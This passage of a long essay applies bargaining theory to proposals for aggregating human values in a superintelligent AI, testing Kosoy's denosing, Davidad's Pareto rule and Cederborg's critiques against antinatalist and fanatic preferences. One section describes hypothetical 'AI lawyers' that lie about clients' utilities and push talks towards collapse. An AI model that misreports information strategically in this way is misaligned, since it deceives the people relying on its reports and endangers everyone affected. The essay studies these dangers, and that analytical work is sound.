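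Suppose Ann and Ben will die unless they agree, and dying is worth 0 to each of them. They could build a shared civilisation, worth 10 to Ann and 5 to Ben, or Ben's favourite civilisation, worth 0 to Ann and 10 to Ben. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which is 50 for the shared civilisation and lower for any lottery between the two, so they build the shared civilisation. Ann then gets her largest possible gain, but Ben gets only half of his. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them the same fraction of their largest possible gain, using a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the shared civilisation and a one-third chance of Ben's favourite. Each can then expect about 6.7 out of 10.

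If Ben's favourite became impossible, the Nash solution would stay the same, because Nash assumed that removing an option the parties don't choose shouldn't change the outcome. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would switch to the shared civilisation, because Ben could then get at most 5. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, note that Nash's assumption can be doubted, because what a party can reasonably demand may depend on the most it could have had. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced it with a monotonicity condition, roughly that a party shouldn't end up worse off when the options improve in its favour.

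Neither solution changes if we multiply all of Ben's utilities by 500, because every Nash product becomes 500 times larger and every fraction stays the same. So Ann and Ben never have to decide how much a loss to one matters compared with a loss to the other. This is the main advantage that bargaining has over adding up utilities.

Some evidence suggests that people find the Nash product fairer than a sum. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked Americans recruited online to choose the best compromise among three health-policy proposals. Each would benefit three equally large groups by stated amounts, for example by shortening the wait for an appointment or adding years of life. The interesting cases were those where the sum and the product favour different proposals. For instance, benefits of 101, 101 and 1 have a larger sum than 51, 51 and 51 but a much smaller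 product.

In these cases, participants who saw only the numbers chose the proposal with the largest product in 116 of 216 answers and the one with the largest sum in 37. With charts, participants chose the largest product in 145 to 165 of 216 answers, depending on the chart. The charts probably affected understanding as well as preference, because when one proposal had both the largest product and the largest sum, participants without charts chose it only a little more often than chance. A 2023 version of GPT-4, a language model now long out of date, chose the largest product even more often than people did, but often chose something else when the same proposal also had the largest sum.

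Every proposal in the experiment helped every group at least slightly, so nobody had a reason to prefer the fallback. The results are therefore about how people like to share benefits, and participants never had to deal with somebody who would be happy for the talks to fail.

### Ann, Ben and Cal

Cal now joins Ann and Ben, and his utility is minus the total suffering. If the three don't agree, everyone dies, which is worth 0 to each of them. Ann and Ben propose a civilisation worth 9 to each of them, but it contains 20 units of suffering, so it is worth −20 to Cal and he turns it down.

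If every inhabited world contains some suffering, Cal will reject them all, even one whose only suffering is a single pinprick. He will also reject any lottery that includes a chance of an inhabited world, because its expected utility for him is negative. No agreement improves on extinction for all three parties, so the bargaining ends in extinction.

Cal is a linear antinatalist, so he counts any reduction in suffering as an improvement. But the fallback is extinction, which gives him 0, the most he can ever get, so Ann and Ben have nothing to offer him. With this fallback, a linear antinatalist blocks the same agreements as an absolutist, who values only the complete absence of suffering.

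Suppose instead that a painless inhabited world is feasible, worth 4 to Ann, 4 to Ben and 0 to Cal. Cal is indifferent between that world and extinction, so he has no reason to block it, and moving from extinction to that world is a Pareto improvement. Ann and Ben still give up a lot to get his agreement, since they each get 4 rather than 9.

The formulas need a small change to give this result. Cal gains nothing, so the Nash product is 4 × 4 × 0 = 0, the same as for extinction, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky fraction for Cal is 0/0. The obvious change is to leave out parties who can't gain, as long as the agreement doesn't make them worse off. If Cal valued happiness, even just as a tie-breaker, he would prefer the painless world and have a positive reason to agree.

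In the earlier case, the fallback if all three fail to agree is the present world, which is worth 5 to Ann, 5 to Ben and −100 to Cal. The civilisation that Cal just rejected, worth 9, 9 and −20, is now a reform that all three want, because Ann and Ben each gain 4 and Cal gains 80. Cal's values are the same in both cases, and they lead to collapse only when he prefers the fallback to every inhabited world.

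The table adds a few other futures for comparison.

| Future | Ann | Ben | Cal | If the fallback is extinction | If the fallback is the present world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fallback | Ann and Ben refuse |
| Painless world | 4 | 4 | 0 | All accept | Ann and Ben refuse |
| Austere reform | 6 | 6 | −5 | Cal refuses | Product of gains: 95 |
| Reform | 9 | 9 | −20 | Cal refuses | Product of gains: 1,280 |
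| Lavish future | 10 | 10 | −90 | Cal refuses | Product of gains: 250 |

With the present world as the fallback, the Nash solution is the reform. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is almost identical. It is a lottery with a 98% chance of the reform and a 2% chance of the lavish future, which gives everyone about 80% of their largest possible gain. Extinction was the only possible result when every inhabited world contained suffering, but it is now ruled out because Ann and Ben would veto it.

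### Choosing the fallback

Since so much depends on the fallback, a designer needs a reason for choosing one. Kosoy thought death was the natural choice in her 2021 proposal because she assumed that, without an AI that serves human values, a runaway AI would kill everyone. If failed talks would instead leave the world roughly as it is, that assumption is wrong, and the scheme gives Cal a threat he doesn't really have. Kosoy's later two-stage scheme replaces the fixed fallback with one set by an earlier round of bargaining.

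Using the present world as the starting point favours people who are content with it. Suppose the present world were worth −1,000 to Cal instead of −100, and nothing else changed. The reform would then have a product of 4 × 4 × 980 = 15,680 and the lavish future a product of 5 × 5 × 910 = 22,750. The group would choose the lavish future, which contains more than four times as much suffering as the reform. Cal gets a worse deal the worse the present is for him, because almost anything is a relief to him. Somebody who wanted to weaken his bargaining position could make the present worse on purpose.

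The philosopher David Gauthier, who based a theory of morality on bargaining, argued that the fallback if bargaining fails must respect some basic moral rules, so that nobody bargains from what they gained by preying on others. That works well for theft and threats, but an antinatalist and her opponents disagree about whether having children wrongs somebody, so they would also disagree about which fallback respects those rules.

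An absolutist does even worse than Cal if the fallback is the present world. He considers every world with any suffering equally bad, so he already has his worst outcome and no reform can make him worse off. He therefore vetoes nothing and has no bargaining power, and the only things anyone could offer him are a painless world and some chance of extinction. If the fallback were extinction instead, he would block every civilisation that contains suffering.

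Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a more abstract fallback, the anti-utopia point, which gives each party the lowest utility it could get from any option. No actual outcome needs to match it. It avoids favouring whoever is comfortable at present, but options that nobody wants can affect it. Suppose someone adds a torture world to the table, worth 0 to Ann and Ben and −10,000 to Cal. The anti-utopia point becomes 0, 0 and −10,000, and Cal loses the reform because the lavish future now beats it by 991,000 to 808,380.

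As a remedy, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest working out the anti-utopia point only from options on the Pareto frontier, where no party can do better without another doing worse. Their reason comes from a case about charitable grants. One application is for migraine research that would inject rats with random chemicals, and both moral theories under consideration rank it below or level with every alternative. They argue that this application shouldn't affect the choice among the others. In the Cal example, the restriction excludes the torture world, so the anti-utopia point becomes 4, 4 and −90, and the reform wins again.

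### A randomly chosen dictator

Another possible fallback is a lottery in which one party, chosen at random, decides for everybody. Suppose a share p of the parties are antinatalists, the rest all want the same civilisation, and every inhabited world contains some suffering. If the talks fail, extinction has probability p and the civilisation has probability 1 − p.

Let S be the amount of suffering in that civilisation. Linear antinatalists expect (1 − p)S from the fallback, so they accept any deal that leaves expected suffering at or below that level. If p is 1%, the others can get their agreement by making the civilisation certain and removing 1% of its suffering. This is a good deal for the others too, unless they consider the cut worse than a 1% risk of extinction.

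The two bargaining solutions differ sharply on how much further the cut should go. Imagine 100 people, one of them a linear antinatalist. The original civilisation is worth 10 to each of the other 99 and extinction is worth 0, so the fallback is worth 9.9 to them. Suppose each 1% cut in suffering costs each of them 0.001. They would then accept a cut of almost 100% rather than fall back on the lottery. If the cut is x%, the Nash product is proportional to

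(0.1 − 0.001x)⁹⁹ × (x − 1)

which is largest when x is 1.99. The lone antinatalist gets a cut of 2%. In the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, she gets a cut of about 50%.

Nash's solution maximises the product of everyone's gains. Each of the 99 people's gains is a separate factor in that product, so a large group pulls the result towards itself. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives everyone the same fraction of their best possible gain, and the result is the same whether one person or 99 people are on the other side. In 2021, Kosoy said that bargaining gives large groups an advantage over small ones. She also thought the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would protect individuals better than Nash's, because it comes close to maximising a minimum. In this example, her remark about large groups holds only for Nash's solution.

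Absolutists are much harder to satisfy. Say an absolutist assigns a utility of 1 to a world without suffering and 0 to every other world, even one where 99% of the civilisation's suffering has been removed. The fallback is worth p to her, and only extinction can bring about a world without suffering, so she accepts only deals that keep the probability of extinction at p or higher.

If 1% of the world's eight billion people were absolutists, every acceptable deal would therefore carry at least a 1% chance that everyone dies. At 1%, the expected number of deaths is 80 million, one for each absolutist. With only eight absolutists, the minimum chance would be one in a billion. Absolutists' influence is now proportional to their numbers, whereas a single absolutist could block every deal if extinction were the fallback. But many people would refuse to take part in a lottery that could end in extinction,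 even if the chance were tiny.

The problem disappears if a painless inhabited world is possible. The others could then replace the 1% chance of extinction with a 1% chance of the painless world, which absolutists like as much as extinction and everyone else presumably prefers.

### Parliaments of moral theories

The same theory can guide one person who is torn between several moral views. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop an idea Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006. The person imagines a Moral Parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and propose compromises, and she does what the parliament decides.

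Newberry and Ord tentatively favour "proportional chances voting", in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. They like it because it stops a bare majority from ignoring everyone else. If the delegates make no deals, each votes for her own theory's favourite option, and the result is the random-dictator lottery. So someone with 1% credence in absolutist antinatalism has one delegate in a hundred who will insist on a 1% chance of extinction, whatever the others offer her.

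Bostrom's original version avoids this by misleading the delegates. They negotiate in the belief that votes translate into chances, but the parliament always takes the option with the most votes. The linear antinatalist's delegate still wins some concessions, because the others want to remove the chance they think her votes give her preferred option. The absolutist's delegate refuses to compromise and loses. This works for imaginary delegates, but real people would want to know the rules they were bargaining under, and an absolutist who learned how the parliament actually decides would realise that she had no bargaining power.

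In *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a forum thread that tried to make the model precise, one participant argued that the lottery over favourites is the natural fallback. Another worried that it gives unlikely theories too much influence, and gave the example of someone who has 90% credence in one theory and 10% in another, and can reach any pair of non-negative utilities x and y with x² + y² ≤ 1. The lottery is worth 0.9 to the likelier theory and 0.1 to the other. An unweighted Nash bargain starting from those values gives the less likely theory about 0.28, by the participant's estimate. A bargain starting from 0 for both theories, and weighted nine to one in favour of the likelier one, was supposed to give the less likely theory only 0.16.

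The second figure is wrong. The weighted bargain maximises x⁹y. On the edge of the feasible set, this gives x² = 0.9 and y² = 0.1, so y is about 0.32. The less likely theory does slightly better from the neutral starting point, so the example doesn't support the worry.

A more serious objection in the thread also applies when there is only one decision to make. Suppose option A is vastly worse than option B according to one theory, but slightly better according to another theory that is slightly more probable. The delegates have no other issues on which to trade votes, so A gets more votes than B. Participants suggested having the delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will come up, or adding dummy bills for them to trade over. Whether humanity should continue is about as close to a single decision as possible, so an antinatalist delegate would face this problem too.

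Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the voting with a Nash bargain in which each theory's gain is raised to the power of the person's credence in that theory. They prove that when there are only two options, the theories disagree about which is better, and the fallback is the anti-utopia point, the solution is again the random-dictator lottery. A person with 1% credence in antinatalism who considers only "civilisation" and "extinction" should therefore choose extinction with a probability of 1%. It doesn't matter here whether the antinatalism is linear or absolutist, because the options include no gentler civilisation that would rank higher on a linear theory.

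More options make compromise possible. In one of their examples, Jenny can kill one person or let two die, and she can give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She splits her credence equally between a theory that puts most weight on where the money goes and one that puts most weight on not killing. Under the Nash approach, if she treats the choices as separate problems, she should toss a coin for each. If she treats them as one problem, she should let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, so that each theory's preference is followed on the issue to which it gives more weight.

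The outcome of bargaining can depend on whether decisions are taken together or separately. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this as a defect, since nobody can consider all of life's decisions at once and there is no privileged way to divide them up. The defect matters a great deal for antinatalism. If the parties bargain first over whether anyone should exist and then over how much suffering to allow, the first step leads to a lottery over extinction. If they bargain over both questions together, a party with a linear theory can accept a civilisation with much less suffering instead. Whoever sets the agenda could therefore decide whether extinction is possible.

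They also object to the way Nash bargaining treats lotteries. Many people who are unsure whether poverty or animal suffering matters more want to divide their donations between the two. The Nash approach can support dividing the money, but it counts a weighted coin toss that sends everything to one cause as equally good. These donors probably wouldn't accept the coin toss as a substitute. The objection seems even stronger when the choice is between civilisation and extinction, because the coin toss might end the world and nobody could redo it.

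Partly for these reasons, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected value across theories. They also assume that every theory ranks gambles by expected utility, and don't know how to avoid assuming this. A theory that gives suffering lexical priority therefore doesn't fit into their product. In a bargain between people, someone with lexical priorities could still use a veto, because she only has to say whether she prefers a deal to the fallback.

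### Lying about what is worse than death

So far, the parties have been assumed to report their utilities honestly. In the 2021 exchange, Kosoy acknowledged that they would have reasons to misreport them. She proposed giving each person an "AI lawyer" that would represent them as well as possible in the bargaining. People would have no reason to deceive their own lawyers, and skilful negotiators would have no advantage over clumsy ones.

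Another participant replied that the lawyers would do the lying themselves. If everyone's death is the fallback, a lawyer can remove an outcome from consideration by claiming that the client finds it worse than death. The lie benefits a client who likes that outcome but likes another one better.

In the earlier case of Ann and Ben, honest reports made the Nash solution the shared civilisation, which is worth 10 to Ann and 5 to Ben. Suppose Ben's lawyer falsely reports that Ben values the shared civilisation at −1. The solution becomes a lottery with a 45% chance of the shared civilisation and a 55% chance of Ben's favourite. Ben's true expected utility rises to about 7.7, and Ann's falls to about 4.5.

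Ann's lawyer can predict this and has a reason to misreport Ann's values. If she reports that Ben's favourite is worth −20 to Ann, rather than its true value of 0, the chance of the shared civilisation rises to 79% and Ann can expect about 7.9. But if Ben's lawyer also reports that the shared civilisation is worth −20 to Ben, Ann appears to need at least a two-thirds chance of it and Ben appears to accept at most one-third. No lottery satisfies both reports, so everyone dies, although Ann and Ben would both have been glad to live in the shared civilisation.

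The participant argued that each lawyer would keep exaggerating until the benefit of a slightly bigger lie no longer justified the extra risk of the talks collapsing. The lawyers would therefore always accept some risk that everyone dies. Making the real consequence of failure milder wouldn't solve the problem, because lawyers who knew about it would have less to fear and lie more, so the talks would fail more often.

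Kosoy agreed that the lawyers weren't a satisfactory solution and listed some alternatives:

- Less powerful AI could help to make digital copies of people's minds, and the main system could then learn their values by inspecting the copies.
- Perfect lie detectors could enforce honesty, though she wondered whether they would catch self-deception.
- The system could learn from data about people's behaviour from before they had a reason to mislead it, if there is enough of it.
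- Its starting assumptions about human values could rule out the most blatant lies.
- Somebody might design rules under which honesty pays, but most known rules of this kind use money, and there are many impossibility results for bargaining without it.

The proposal about starting assumptions poses the greatest risk to a sincere antinatalist. Hardly anybody prefers death to every inhabited world, so a system that assumes ordinary human values might classify her report as an especially blatant lie. It would be an odd lie, though, because a liar wants to rule out every deal except the ones he likes, and rejecting all inhabited worlds leaves only extinction. The claim would help him mainly if a painless world is possible and he wants that one, since he could then force the others to accept it by pretending to be Cal.

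## Guaranteeing every person a minimum

A veto guarantees each person only an outcome no worse than the fallback. If the fallback is everyone's death, the guarantee is weak, because someone hated by millions of people could still get a life barely better than death. Kosoy acknowledged that Nash's solution could have this result. She wanted a much higher minimum, a private utopia for every living person, and proposed a two-stage bargain to secure it.

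### Private utopias

In Kosoy's scheme, people who want the same things could share a utopia, and the AI could create any number of new people in each one. Nobody could simulate a person who is already alive without that person's consent. Dai asked whether a utopia's owners could still create low-status people to dominate. Kosoy said they could and that this might be bad, but she still preferred it to a universe of paperclips.

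Kosoy told Dai that the selfish part of him had nothing to fear as long as he was one of the AI's customers. That seems right, but a negative utilitarian can't be reassured by her own utopia if the other eight billion people's utopias contain suffering.

Even worlds with kindly owners would probably contain some suffering. Kosoy's tentative sketch of her ideal world includes both good and bad events, because she thinks a world where nothing bad happened would be boring. She would rule out true death, permanent damage to someone's mind and eternal torture. She would also have high status and an especially important role, which not everybody there could have. Most people would find this a fairly modest wish, but an antinatalist would see it as a plan to create people who will suffer, partly so that somebody else can have an interesting life.

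Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, makes a similar proposal to avoid combining people's values. He assumes that an AI can learn exactly what each person wants, and suggests giving each person a simulated universe that adjusts to their wishes. A user could be a king, a slave or a villain, and the universe need not be fair or free of suffering. Two people could share a universe, but Yampolskiy thinks they should be able to "divorce", because sharing means compromise.

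If each of eight billion owners had 1,000 conscious companions, these universes would contain eight trillion new people. Even if each of them suffered only a hundredth as much as the average person does today, their total suffering would be ten times that of everyone now alive. And if just one owner in a million wanted victims, 8,000 universes would have them.

Yampolskiy mentions that the other characters could be philosophical zombies, which behave like people but have no experiences. An antinatalist who objects only to suffering could accept a universe whose owner is its only conscious inhabitant, provided the owner didn't suffer. But many people want real friends and real children, and Yampolskiy doesn't say they must settle for imitations. It might also be hard to check whether the characters have experiences. Yampolskiy describes a test in which users try to work out whether their surroundings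 are artificial, but a simulation could pass it either way. He also suggests copying one person's mind at different points in life and running each copy in its own simulation. Häyry would object to every copy because he regards copying a mind as another kind of birth.

Yampolskiy claims that personal universes are "strictly superior" for everyone except those who want other people's values to be less well served. He also warns that people with extreme preferences might try to sabotage the simulations. The fifth member falls outside his exception because she doesn't want to frustrate anyone's values, but she could easily prefer one small, gentle civilisation to eight billion universes full of new people. The exception should therefore cover anyone who cares what happens in universes other than their own.

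Another safeguard is to give the new people rights. A commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, a forum post by Thomas Cederborg about coherent extrapolated volition, proposed forbidding any outcome that contains someone who doesn't consent to being there, and always allowing suicide. A right to leave would prevent the long imprisonment of unwilling victims, which a linear antinatalist should count as a big improvement. The rule wouldn't satisfy someone who objects, as Shiffrin does, to imposing life without consent, because a person has to exist before they can refuse. An AI could also satisfy the rule by designing people who would consent to almost anything.

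### How denosing works

Kosoy's repair starts with "denosing", which she names after "nosy preferences", or preferences about other people's lives. She calls the participants users. An outcome consists of each user's lifetime experiences, written xᵢ for user i, and everything else that anyone's utility depends on, written y.

The scheme then has four steps:

1. Alter each user's utility function so that it treats every other user's experiences as already ideal by that user's lights.
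2. Hold a bargain using the altered functions, with everyone's death as the fallback.
3. Work out how much each user's true utility function values the result.
4. Hold another bargain using the true functions, with the values from step 3 as the fallback.

If uᵢ is the true utility function of user i, the altered function is

(Dᵢuᵢ)(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = max over x′ of uᵢ(xᵢ, x′, y)

Here x₋ᵢ stands for the other users' actual experiences, and x′ ranges over all the experiences they could have had. The formula gives user i's utility when user i's own experiences and y stay the same and everyone else's experiences are replaced with the ones user i would like best. Since x₋ᵢ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, user i no longer has any reason to bargain over how the other users' lives go.

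Suppose a group of people hate Xavier. If everyone gets a private utopia, Xavier and each of his enemies have a utility of 10. If the AI punishes Xavier, his utility falls to 1, just above the 0 assigned to death, and each enemy's rises to 11. In a single Nash bargain, 99 enemies are enough to make his punishment certain. Denosing gives each enemy 11 in both cases, because the altered utility function is calculated as if Xavier were suffering. Only Xavier's utility then differs between the options, so the first bargain gives him his utopia. The second bargain starts from that outcome, and he can veto punishment because it would take him from 10 to 1.

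This is a clever solution to the problem of Xavier, but a critic in the thread found a gap. One user might want to live through another user's suffering in every detail, which would create a copy of the victim. The copy's suffering would be part of the first user's own experience, which denosing leaves alone. Kosoy was cautiously optimistic that a more rigorous theory could exclude copies of other users, but the critic wasn't sure this would stop someone who described the victim indirectly.

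### What denosing does to an antinatalist

Let a, b and c be the suffering of Ann, Ben and Cal, and r the suffering of everyone else. Cal's true utility is −(a + b + c + r). Denosing replaces Ann's and Ben's experiences with the ones Cal would like best, which contain no suffering, so his altered utility is −(c + r).

The r is still there because only people alive when the AI starts are users. Kosoy justified this rule by saying that the AI can have reliable access only to people who exist, and that only they need to agree to launching it. She added that if existing people want future people to be treated well, their utility functions already include that wish. That is true, but under her definitions the wish concerns y, because no user has a future person's experiences. Ordinary denosing removes Cal's concern for Ann and Ben, but it doesn't alter y, so his concern for everyone who might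 be born remains.

Suppose that in the futures from the earlier bargain, Cal himself never suffers, Ann and Ben together account for 1 unit of suffering in the austere reform, 5 in the reform and 10 in the lavish future, and new people account for the rest. Suppose also that denosing doesn't change Ann's or Ben's utilities. The last column is for a stronger version of denosing, which also removes Cal's concern for y.

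| Future | Ann and Ben, each | Cal, true utility | Cal, ordinary denosing | Cal, amplified denosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Painless world | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Austere reform | 6 | −5 | −4 | 0 |
| Reform | 9 | −20 | −15 | 0 |
| Lavish future | 10 | −90 | −80 | 0 |

Ordinary denosing doesn't change the result, because Cal vetoes the same three futures as before. If a painless world is possible, the first bargain leads to it, and it becomes the fallback for the second. Cal then vetoes any move to a future with suffering. If a painless world isn't possible, both bargains end in extinction.

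The outcome would change if nobody new ever came to exist. With r at zero and no pain in his own life, the altered Cal has no complaint, however much Ann and Ben suffer. Their suffering matters again in the second bargain, but by then the group has a fallback in which everyone is alive, so Cal can no longer insist on extinction.

Counting future people as users would, oddly, weaken Cal's position, because denosing would then cover their experiences too and he would have no reason to block their creation in the first bargain. But the scheme would require their utility functions before anyone had decided whether they would exist.

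### Amplified denosing

Kosoy suggested applying "amplified denosing" to outliers. The maximum is then taken over y as well:

(Dᵢuᵢ)(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = max over x′ and y′ of uᵢ(xᵢ, x′, y′)

Only user i's own experiences now affect the result. Cal's altered utility is −c, which is 0 in every row of the table, so he has no reason to veto anything in the first bargain.

When the critic asked about this, Kosoy said she would be fine with applying it to negative utilitarians who would truly hold to their view. It prevents the collapse, but with Cal treated as indifferent, Ann and Ben choose the lavish future. Cal's true preferences count again in the second bargain, which starts from 10, 10 and −90, but Ann and Ben already have their favourite future and would veto any change that made them worse off.

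Cal could still get rid of suffering that Ann and Ben don't mind losing, but otherwise he gets the future he likes least in the table. He did much better when the present world was the fallback, since the group then chose the reform. The scheme guarantees Cal a painless life of his own but doesn't limit anyone else's pain. The two-stage bargain would still have led to the lavish future if that future had contained 1,000 units of suffering, ten times as many as the present world.

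An antinatalist who also wanted things for herself would have more to offer. Suppose the first bargain gives each of the five members 20 galaxies for their private utopias, and the fifth member would happily live on one. In the second bargain, she could offer each of the others 4.75 galaxies in exchange for removing the worst suffering from theirs, which might win large concessions. But a bargain based on people's gains may not give many galaxies to someone who has little use for them, so the least selfish antinatalist may have the least to trade.

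The critic's main objection was that amplified denosing might also silence altruists who worry about extreme suffering. Consider Dora, who is glad for humanity to continue but would prefer extinction to any serious risk of mass torture. Ann and Ben can have a safe future, worth 9 to each of them, or a risky one, worth 10 to each, with a 1% chance of torture. Both futures are worth 5 to Dora if nobody is tortured, and torture is worth −10,000, so the risky future is worth 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −95.05 to her. With her concern for y intact, she vetoes the risky future and everyone gets the safe one. With amplified denosing, Ann and Ben choose the risky future in the first bargain, and Dora has to offer them something in exchange for giving it up.

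Ann and Ben might be grateful for Dora's veto if they had underestimated the risk. Future people are not users, so only users like Dora can speak for them, and amplified denosing removes the preferences that lead her to do so. The scheme can't apply amplified denosing to everybody either, because, as the critic pointed out, nobody's preferences would then determine y.

A designer therefore needs a rule for telling Dora from Cal. A rule that singles out anyone who would rather die than accept some future that the others want would catch both. A better rule would single out anyone who rejects every inhabited future that contains suffering, as Cal does but Dora doesn't. But this rule would also catch a painless-world advocate who is right about what is possible. Making agreement impossible can't be sufficient grounds for excluding someone, since there is usually more than one set of people whose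 exclusion would allow the rest to agree. The group could reach an agreement by silencing Cal, or by silencing Ann and Ben.

### Whether a few people can hold the bargain to ransom

The critic worried that accommodating people with odd moral views would mean giving up most of what everybody else valued. After Kosoy replied that bargaining favours large groups, the critic conceded that small groups couldn't force everyone else to meet their demands.

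The concession was too generous. A group's size can affect which agreement the bargain selects, at least under Nash's solution, but only among the agreements that nobody vetoes. With extinction as the fallback and ordinary denosing, one Cal can block every future in which any new person suffers, even if eight billion people oppose him. The concession holds for people like Xavier's enemies, whose odd preferences concern other users, but it holds for Cal only if the scheme identifies him and applies amplified denosing.

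The scheme would have to identify every such person. If one person in a million were like Cal, there would be about 8,000 of them, and a test that caught 99.9% would miss eight. People who knew about the test would also have a reason to pose as Doras. If committed negative utilitarians are rare, as Kosoy guesses, fewer people would lose their say over y, but that wouldn't protect the bargain from the ones the test misses.

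### Allowing only Pareto improvements

Another way to guarantee a minimum is to forbid the AI to make anybody worse off. The alignment researcher known as Davidad proposed this for a bargain in which a randomly chosen person decides the outcome if the talks fail. That person could choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). An antinatalist chosen this way couldn't order extinction, since nearly everyone else would be worse off.

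In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* and the discussion below it, Cederborg argues that this rule could leave the AI with no permitted action. His main example is Bob, who believes a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics. Bob considers an AI that neglects this duty unethical, and he would rather have no superintelligence than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world. Dave is a heretic who doesn't want to be punished. If the AI punishes Dave, Dave is worse off than he would be without the AI. If it doesn't, Bob is worse off by his own standards, whatever else it does for him. So no action is a Pareto improvement. In a population of billions, one person like Bob and one person he wants to punish are enough to produce this result.

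One commenter replied that people who dislike each other's gains can often still make a deal. Suppose nine heretics and one fanatic can make 20 cakes. The fanatic values each cake he gets at +1 and each cake a heretic gets at −1. If he gets 11 and each heretic gets one, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 and everybody is better off. But Bob doesn't trade this way, because for him no number of cakes makes up for an unethical AI. He doesn't weigh its other actions when he decides whether it is unethical.

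The commenter also hoped that Bob would change his mind after learning more and reflecting. Cederborg replied that learning new facts needn't change what someone values. He thinks Bob's attitude is probably stable because it is so simple, with one kind of outrage leading directly to one verdict. The view that only suffering matters could be stable for the same reason.

Cal, an antinatalist, would restrict the AI differently from Bob, who wants punishment rather than extinction. If a future had a million times as many people as there would be without superintelligence, and each suffered a thousandth as much, nearly everyone would call it a great improvement. But Cal would veto it, because total suffering would be 1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000 times as great, leaving him worse off by his own standards. To get his consent, the AI would have to cut suffering per person to a millionth of what it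 would be without superintelligence.

Cal would also veto saving humanity from extinction. Suppose humanity would die out in 1,000 years without superintelligence, and the AI could keep the same number of people alive at any one time for a billion years, again with a thousandth of the suffering per year. Total suffering would again be 1,000 times as great as without the AI. In effect, a linear antinatalist turns Davidad's rule into a cap on total suffering, set at the amount humanity would have suffered without the AI.

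This is a severe restriction, but it leaves the AI plenty to do, whereas Bob leaves it nothing. The AI could cure diseases and prevent wars, and Cal would be delighted as long as births didn't rise too much. The cap could even be generous if Cal cares about animals. Let H be the human suffering and A the animal suffering in the world without superintelligence. Cal would accept a future with 1,000H of human suffering and no animal suffering if 1,000H is at most H + A, so A must be at least 999H. That isn't absurd, given how many wild animals there are. Cal might then agree to a vast human civilisation in return for an end to suffering in nature, though a user who wants nature left alone could veto the deal.

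An absolutist would place a stranger restriction on the AI. If humanity had a 10% chance of dying out immediately without superintelligence, he would accept only actions that kept the chance of a world without suffering at 10% or more. Unless the AI could create a world where people lived without suffering, it would have to leave humanity at risk of extinction.

An antinatalist could also reason exactly as Bob does, if she believed that an AI that could stop all births but allows them is unethical, and that having no superintelligence is better than having an unethical one. If another user insisted on having children, the AI would then be unable to do anything. A rule that gives everyone a veto has to work even for antinatalists who think this, though few seem likely to. Häyry, for one, wouldn't impose extinction on people who want to live.

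### Changing the baseline

The commenter then suggested comparing each action with what would happen if the finished AI did nothing. Bob could no longer complain that an unethical AI exists, because it would exist in the baseline too. He would also have to consider that its builders, or somebody else, would probably try again.

Cederborg answered with Bob2, who agrees with Bob except that he doesn't consider an AI a person if it never acts. Bob2 therefore doesn't think an unethical AI is in charge until it does something. He finds the baseline acceptable and thinks every action by a non-punishing AI makes things worse, so again nothing is permitted. The commenter found Bob2 less convincing than Bob and no longer considered this objection the biggest problem. Bob2 does seem more contrived, but that helps little if one such person in eight billion is enough to rule out every action.

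The new baseline also makes Cal harder to satisfy. If the AI does nothing and someone else tries again, the next AI might kill everyone, which is the outcome Cal likes best. Suppose the present world continues unless the next AI kills everyone, and is worth 5 to Ann, 5 to Ben and −100 to Cal. The table shows which of the earlier futures would be Pareto improvements.

| Chance that a later AI kills everyone | Baseline for Ann and Ben, each | Baseline for Cal | Permitted futures |
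|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | −100 | Austere reform, reform, lavish future |
| 50% | 2.5 | −50 | Painless world, austere reform, reform |
| 90% | 0.5 | −10 | Painless world, austere reform |
| 99% | 0.05 | −1 | Painless world |

As the world becomes more dangerous, Ann and Ben would accept less and Cal would demand more. If the danger is 99% and a painless world is impossible, the rule permits none of these futures. The AI could still take a gamble with a 20% chance of the austere reform and an 80% chance of extinction. This gamble is worth 1.2 to Ann and Ben and −1 to Cal, so it leaves nobody worse off than the baseline. But then a rule meant to protect everyone would let the AI save humanity only by taking an 80% risk of killing everybody.

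The commenter's other idea was to ignore preferences for someone else's misfortune. People could object to Dave cracking his knuckles but couldn't demand that Dave suffer. This would remove many fanatics' demands, but not the fifth member's, because she doesn't want anyone to suffer. Cederborg gave an example of a deadlock without any malice. Two followers of ancient Egyptian religion each believe that a powerful AI must restore a sacred temple, but they disagree about which one. The builders of the later temple reused stones from the earlier one, and both restorations require those stones. Each demand is harmless and easy to meet, but the AI can't meet both. If each believer would rather have no superintelligence than one that neglects this duty, nothing is permitted.

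Cederborg thinks the underlying fault is that people have no special say over preferences that concern them. He argues that each person should have meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts other people's preferences about her, which he considers necessary for safety but not sufficient. Dave could then resist Bob's wish to punish him, and Ann and Ben could resist an antinatalist's wish that they stop existing. The rule wouldn't settle whether the AI should create anyone new, because possible people can't exercise influence. Ann couldn't invoke it on behalf of those who would be happy, nor could Cal on behalf of those who would suffer.

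## Excluding the view or compromising with it

Amplified denosing removes an antinatalist's say over other people's futures because including it would wreck the bargain. That is a practical reason, and she can fairly ask for a better one. Some economists and philosophers have argued, for reasons unconnected with antinatalism, that a group shouldn't count every preference its members have.

### Preferences that might not count

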